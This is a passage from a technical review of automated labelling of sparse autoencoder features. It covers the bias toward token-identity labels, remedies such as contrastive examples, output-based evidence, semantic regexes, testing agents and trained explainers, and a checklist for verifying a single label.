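Both times, the broader sample moved the label toward the surface of the text. This improved the label for the first latent, which probably detects the string "buff". For the food latent, the weaker firings seem to have made the subject harder to identify, and the explainer described the grammar around the marked tokens instead. Broader sampling therefore corrects labels that fit only the strongest firings, but it doesn't steer labels toward context rather than tokens. The same limit applies to the random passages in Zhuo and colleagues' mixture-of-experts prompt.

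A pipeline could write one label from each sample and keep the one that scores higher. Standard scoring would easily identify the right label for the food latent. Labelling a million features costs about $200, but by Paulo and colleagues' estimates, scoring a million labels by both fuzzing and detection with Llama 70B would cost about $12,600. Having two candidates for each feature would double the scoring cost.

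A step-by-step prompt that directs the explainer to the surrounding text made little difference. The median detection score was 0.73 with the prompt and 0.74 without it, and the median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76. This result doesn't rule out a benefit, because tests with random negatives would show little improvement even if the prompt had added correct conditions to many labels. The prompt also slowed labelling considerably, and it was left out of the main experiments.

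### Uses of the token that do not fire

Contrastive examples address the cause of the bias more directly. The explainer receives texts that activate the feature alongside texts that contain the token but do not activate it. In the invented "bank" case, adding one text in which "bank" did not activate the feature lowered the probability of the token-identity label from 80% to about 17%.

Random non-activating text seldom contains the token. Counterexamples from latents with similar decoder directions, which Paulo and colleagues suggest but do not test, can also lack it. The best evidence that contrasting examples help is still the revision step used by Bills and colleagues, which raised scores but did not distinguish missing context from other faults in the explanations.

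The necessary texts take almost no extra work to find, because the pipeline has already recorded where each feature fires in its corpus. A word that makes up 0.01% of the text occurs about 1,000 times in ten million tokens. Choosing among those uses is harder. Suppose a latent fires on 95% of all uses of "bank", whatever the context, and misses the rest because of noise. If the pipeline shows the explainer ten firing uses and ten non-firing ones, the even split makes the firing look dependent on context, and the explainer may invent a condition to account for it.

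Ten uses drawn at random would avoid this. The latent that fires on 95% of uses would fail to fire on three or more of the ten only about 1% of the time, whereas a latent for the financial sense would fail to fire on about three on average. When the context is rare, as with "so far", few if any of the random uses would activate the feature, so the explainer would also need the usual activating excerpts. Telling the explainer how often the feature fires on the token overall would also help.

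### Evidence from the model's output

A feature's effect on the output can reveal context that isn't apparent from the highlighted tokens. Bricken and colleagues found many features that fire on "the", one of which makes the model more likely to output "quotient" and "subgroup". An explainer that receives those two words along with the excerpts has evidence that the context is mathematical.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of getting such evidence. VocabProj converts a feature's direction *v* into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

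w = W_U LayerNorm(v),

where W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into predictions. The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange instead sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 short passages, then lists the tokens whose scores rise or fall most.

They judged each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge model receives three sets of texts, each written with a different feature amplified, and must pick the set that matches the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

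Labels from excerpts did better than labels from output evidence on the input test, but worse on the output test. Combining the two usually worked best. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B's main activations, adding VocabProj's tokens to the excerpts raised the share of labels that passed the input test from about 57% to 67%. This may be partly because the promoted tokens indicate the subject of the text.

The input test is too lenient to show how often the added evidence corrects a token-identity label, though. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only in its financial sense, which accounts for seven in ten uses. The label "the word 'bank'" passes if at least one of five sentences is financial, which would happen 99.8% of the time with random uses of the word. The test catches a missing context only when the context is rare. For the "so far" latent, with one "so" in twenty followed by "far", the label "the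 word 'so'" would pass about 23% of the time.

Output evidence can also make labels more abstract. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests. In 41% the labels were similar, and in 23% the output label named a broader concept. In another 23% the labels described different aspects that made sense together. For instance, one feature fires on text about competition in business and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". In the remaining 13% the labels had no clear relation.

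Some features are hard to describe by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. It fires wherever such a word is likely to come next, and the tokens there share no simple pattern. Its input label had a detection score of only 0.6. Neither a list of highlighted words nor a description of the preceding text would capture what such a latent does.

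VocabProj needs one matrix multiplication per feature and TokenChange needs at most two runs of the model, so both take much less compute than searching a corpus. They also work for latents that never fire in the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such latents from Gemma 2 2B and used the output evidence to write prompts for them. The prompts activated 62% of the latents trained on the model's main activations, but only 9% of those trained on the output of its MLP layers, the layers that contain its neurons. Both methods work less well for features that are hard to express in words, such as ones that track position in a text.

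*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) extends the approach to neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Its method, ROTATE, searches near a neuron's weights for directions that each affect a few tokens strongly and most others very little. An explainer labels each direction from its tokens and activating excerpts, and the neuron's final label combines these descriptions. In head-to-head comparisons, the combined labels won two to three times as often as labels from either of two baselines, one of which used excerpts plus promoted tokens. Combining descriptions should help when a neuron's strongest excerpts show only one of its meanings. But the search selects for directions concentrated on a few tokens, so it may also bias the descriptions towards particular words.

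### A stricter language for labels

English labels often don't make clear whether they name a word or an idea. Two latents in Gemma 2 2B that fire on the token "Advertisement" had the English labels "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", and a reader could easily take these for different features. In the structured language of Boggust and colleagues, both latents got the same label, `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

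A label in this language is called a semantic regex. The explainer has to choose among an exact string (*symbol*), a word in all its forms (*lexeme*) and a class of meanings (*field*). It can also combine them in sequence, list them as alternatives, or add a context. The right label for the "bank" latent would be something like `@{:context finance:}([:symbol bank:])`.

But the context is optional, so an explainer can leave it out as easily as in English. The benefit is that the omission becomes explicit. `[:symbol bank:]` plainly includes riverbanks, so a reader knows to test the feature on them.

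Semantic regexes were about as accurate as English labels on 100 latents per layer from three sets of SAEs, with GPT-4o-mini as the explainer. Their clarity was at most five percentage points worse in any set. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two English formats.

To test consistency, Boggust and colleagues had the explainer label each of a small sample of GPT-2 latents five times, with different excerpts each time. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% for the two English formats. Consistency helps with spotting duplicate features, but it doesn't protect against surface token bias, because an explainer could give the same wrong label every time, such as `[:symbol bank:]` for the financial latent.

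#### Do the labels show that later features are more complex?

Boggust and colleagues also labelled 1,000 latents in each layer and counted the parts of each label. In later layers, labels had more parts, with fewer lexemes and more fields. They take this as evidence that features become more complex and abstract with depth.

The explainer's bias could account for some of the trend. GPT-4o-mini received only each latent's ten strongest excerpts. If all ten highlight the same token, a label naming that token fits them perfectly, even if the latent depends on context, whereas varied tokens require a more general label. Heap and colleagues found that latents in later layers of trained models fire on a wider variety of tokens, so labels could grow more abstract with depth even if the share of context-dependent latents stayed the same.

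Evidence that relies less on labels gives the trend some support. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. They classified many of these latents by measurement, for example of how closely activation follows the distance from the last full stop. Early layers had more latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph, middle layers had more that reflect the text's topic, and the last layers had more that shape the output. These very active latents are unusual, so the pattern may not hold for other latents.

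Their results suggest another reason for complicated labels in the last layers. One latent in layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with "R". An explainer that sees only where the latent fires might need a long list of alternatives to describe it, even though its effect on the output is simple.

#### Can people use these labels?

Boggust and colleagues showed 24 AI experts a label and asked for three phrases that would activate the feature and one near miss that would not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. This tests whether people know where the feature stops firing, which a token-identity label gets wrong.

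Participants did as well or better with semantic regexes on 9 of the 12 features. This is suggestive but weak evidence, since a result of at least 9 out of 12 would happen about 7% of the time by chance. Both kinds of label were accurate for every feature, so the study couldn't show what happens when a label is wrong.

Including context in a label misled a participant in one case but helped in another. One feature fires on forms of "expected to". Its English label added that the phrase indicates anticipation about the future, and a participant wrongly thought that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the feature. The semantic regex named only the words, which was enough. Another feature fires on days of the week within full sentences. The label `[:field days of the week:]` omitted the sentence context and led many participants to write just "Monday", which activated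 the feature only slightly. An English label that mentioned specific events led to longer phrases and stronger firing.

### Agents that run tests

An explainer that can run its own tests can write the sentence about the canoe and see whether the latent fires. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built such an agent in *SAGE*. GPT-5 proposes four possible labels from the ten excerpts that activate a feature most strongly, writes a test text for each label and receives the feature's activation on it. It then accepts, rejects or revises the label, or tries another text. When it has accepted or rejected every label or run out of turns, it combines the accepted labels into a final one.

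The Neuronpedia label for one latent in Gemma 2 2B described synchronizing parallel computing tasks, especially with "lock-related constructs". The agent found that the latent fires on lock commands in several programming languages but not on "He turned the lock on the door." This covers half of the two-by-two test. A latent in Qwen3-4B was labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but it did not fire on "won't" or "don't". The agent narrowed the label to the ending of "can't", so whether the latent fires depends on the word just before the apostrophe.

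The agent also corrected an overly abstract label. A latent had been labelled as detecting land-based habitats and animals, but the agent found that it responded to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. None of the four published comparisons starts from a token-identity label, so they show that the agent can find a context but not how often it would add a missing one to such a label.

Han and colleagues compared their labels with GPT-5 labels from Neuronpedia on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in each of three models. Generative accuracy is the share of new texts written from a label that activate the feature at more than half its recorded maximum. Averaged over the twelve layers, it rose from 0.30 with the GPT-5 labels to 0.59 with theirs, and it improved in every layer. This measure penalises labels that omit the context a feature depends on. For example, if texts written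 from the label "the word 'bank'" used the word in random senses, the label would score at most about 0.7 on the financial latent. Predictive accuracy, a simulation score on new excerpts, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

The labels from Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent scored only as well as Delphi's, but the scores used give little credit for context. The choice of measure probably explains part of the difference between the two results.

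Han and colleagues' procedure can still confirm a bad label. The agent first writes a text that *should* activate the feature if the label is right, and a strong response counts in the label's favour. Suppose a feature responds only to financial banks but is labelled "the word 'bank'". The agent might write about a deposit, see the feature fire and accept the label. It would find the error only if it also tried a riverbank. A simple safeguard would be to require at least one test with the same token in an unrelated context.

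The agent's main drawback is its cost. With ten candidate labels, it used about 26,500 tokens per turn, whereas the forty excerpts in an ordinary prompt contain 1,280 tokens. Paulo and colleagues' estimates for Llama 70B imply a price of roughly $0.34 per million tokens, so a single turn for each of a million features would cost about $9,000. Agents are therefore better suited to the few hundred features that matter in a particular study than to a whole SAE.

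### Training the explainer

SAEExplainer, from He and colleagues, moves most of the testing into training. Instead of reading excerpts, the explainer receives the feature's decoder direction *v*, which the method adds to the explainer's own activation *h* at a placeholder in the prompt:

h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v.

The scaling gives the added direction the same size as the existing activation. He et al. first train the explainer to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels. The explainer then writes several candidate labels for each new feature, and another model writes texts based on each candidate. Each candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces in the subject model. Further training teaches the explainer to prefer the best-scoring candidate over a plausible one that scored lower. A second round repeats this with candidates from the improved explainer.

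Averaging their results for two layers in each of three models gives the following generative accuracies:

| Source of the labels | Average generative accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels (GPT-4o-mini) | 27% |
| Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 41% |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% |
| SAEExplainer | 49% |

Training produced the best labels, but switching to a stronger ordinary explainer achieved most of the improvement. Switching is also much easier for someone with only a few labels to improve.

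SAEExplainer's scoring method does little to reward candidate labels that specify context. Suppose a feature activates on "bank" only in the financial sense, and another model writes five texts for the label "the word 'bank'". If just one of them is about money, the label can score as high as one that specifies the financial sense. He et al. discard features whose candidates all score about the same, which may remove many of the cases in which the candidates differ only in context. Scoring each candidate by the share of its texts that activate the feature would reward context more strongly.

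Training also does not penalise labels that are too narrow. One latent's label changed from naval ships in general to the building and commissioning of ships, particularly Royal Navy ships, including their cancellations and fates. The label's generative accuracy rose from 0 to 1, but that shows only that texts about such ships activate the latent. To find out whether other texts do too, we would need a sample of the latent's activations chosen without regard to the label.

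Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, likewise train a model to label a feature from its decoder direction alone, but without the feedback from activations. Highlighted words can't mislead their model directly, because it receives no excerpts. But its training labels come from Neuronpedia, where explainers wrote them from top-activating examples. A language model filtered out labels that were vague or poorly supported by those examples, but a token-identity label for a context-dependent feature could easily pass that filter.

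The best version, trained on 48,000 labels for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for 52% to 56% of new features in two broad samples. Agreement was 80.5% for 200 features from the start of the SAE's list. Some of this agreement could come from reproducing mistakes in Neuronpedia's labels, so it does not show that the labels are correct.

Some disagreements between the trained model and Neuronpedia suggest that reading the direction can correct over-abstraction. Neuronpedia described one latent as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever", which was the most active token in every top excerpt. The trained model also identified a latent for words that start with "gu", such as "guarana" and "gucci". But Meng and colleagues checked these cases against top-activating excerpts, which can't show whether the first latent fires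 on every "forever".

A decoder direction may also not fully reveal when a latent fires, because the encoder determines that. The decoder direction represents what the latent adds when it fires. Although the encoder and decoder are related, a condition such as "only after 'don't'" might leave little trace in the decoder.

Once trained, either model can label a feature from a short prompt, without another search through a corpus. SAEVerbalizer also worked on a second SAE for the same layer without further training. Changing the SAE itself, for instance by giving it a table of token vectors, is a different kind of remedy because it changes the features being labeled.

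### Checking one label

Someone who plans to rely on a particular label can check it without improving the whole pipeline. The checks below test the label "the word 'bank'" with methods that have exposed bad labels in published work. Han and colleagues got their activations through Neuronpedia's interface, so checking features on that site may not require running the subject model.

1. **Make the label explicit.** Decide whether it covers only the token "bank" or also "Bank" and "banks", and write "in any context" if it gives no context. If its fuzzing score is far above its detection score, suspect a missing context. One latent that Paulo and colleagues describe fires on some uses of "is", and its label, about verbs that link a subject to more information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection.

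2. **Read excerpts from the whole range of firing strengths.** If the weaker ones highlight "loan" and "deposit", the label is too narrow. If they all highlight "bank", this check can't distinguish a token detector from a latent for the financial sense.

3. **Look at random uses of the token.** Take them from ordinary text, without regard to whether the feature fires. If it misses a share *m* of all uses, the chance of seeing at least one miss in *n* is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Ten uses are enough to reveal a 30% miss rate 97% of the time, but a 5% rate requires about 60. One miss could be noise, so check whether the misses have a context in common.

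4. **Write sentences for the two-by-two test.** About ten for each combination of token and context should do, with the context before the token. This step is especially useful when the corpus has few uses of the token outside its usual context.

5. **Look at the tokens that the feature promotes.** If they have a clear theme and the excerpts don't, the label should probably describe the effect on the output. Amplifying the feature while the model writes can test that.

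6. **Test the corrected label against the old one on new texts that all contain "bank".** Choose texts so that the feature fires on half of them, and have someone who hasn't seen the activations apply each label. "The word 'bank'" will be right half the time, so the new label has to do clearly better than that to justify its extra words.
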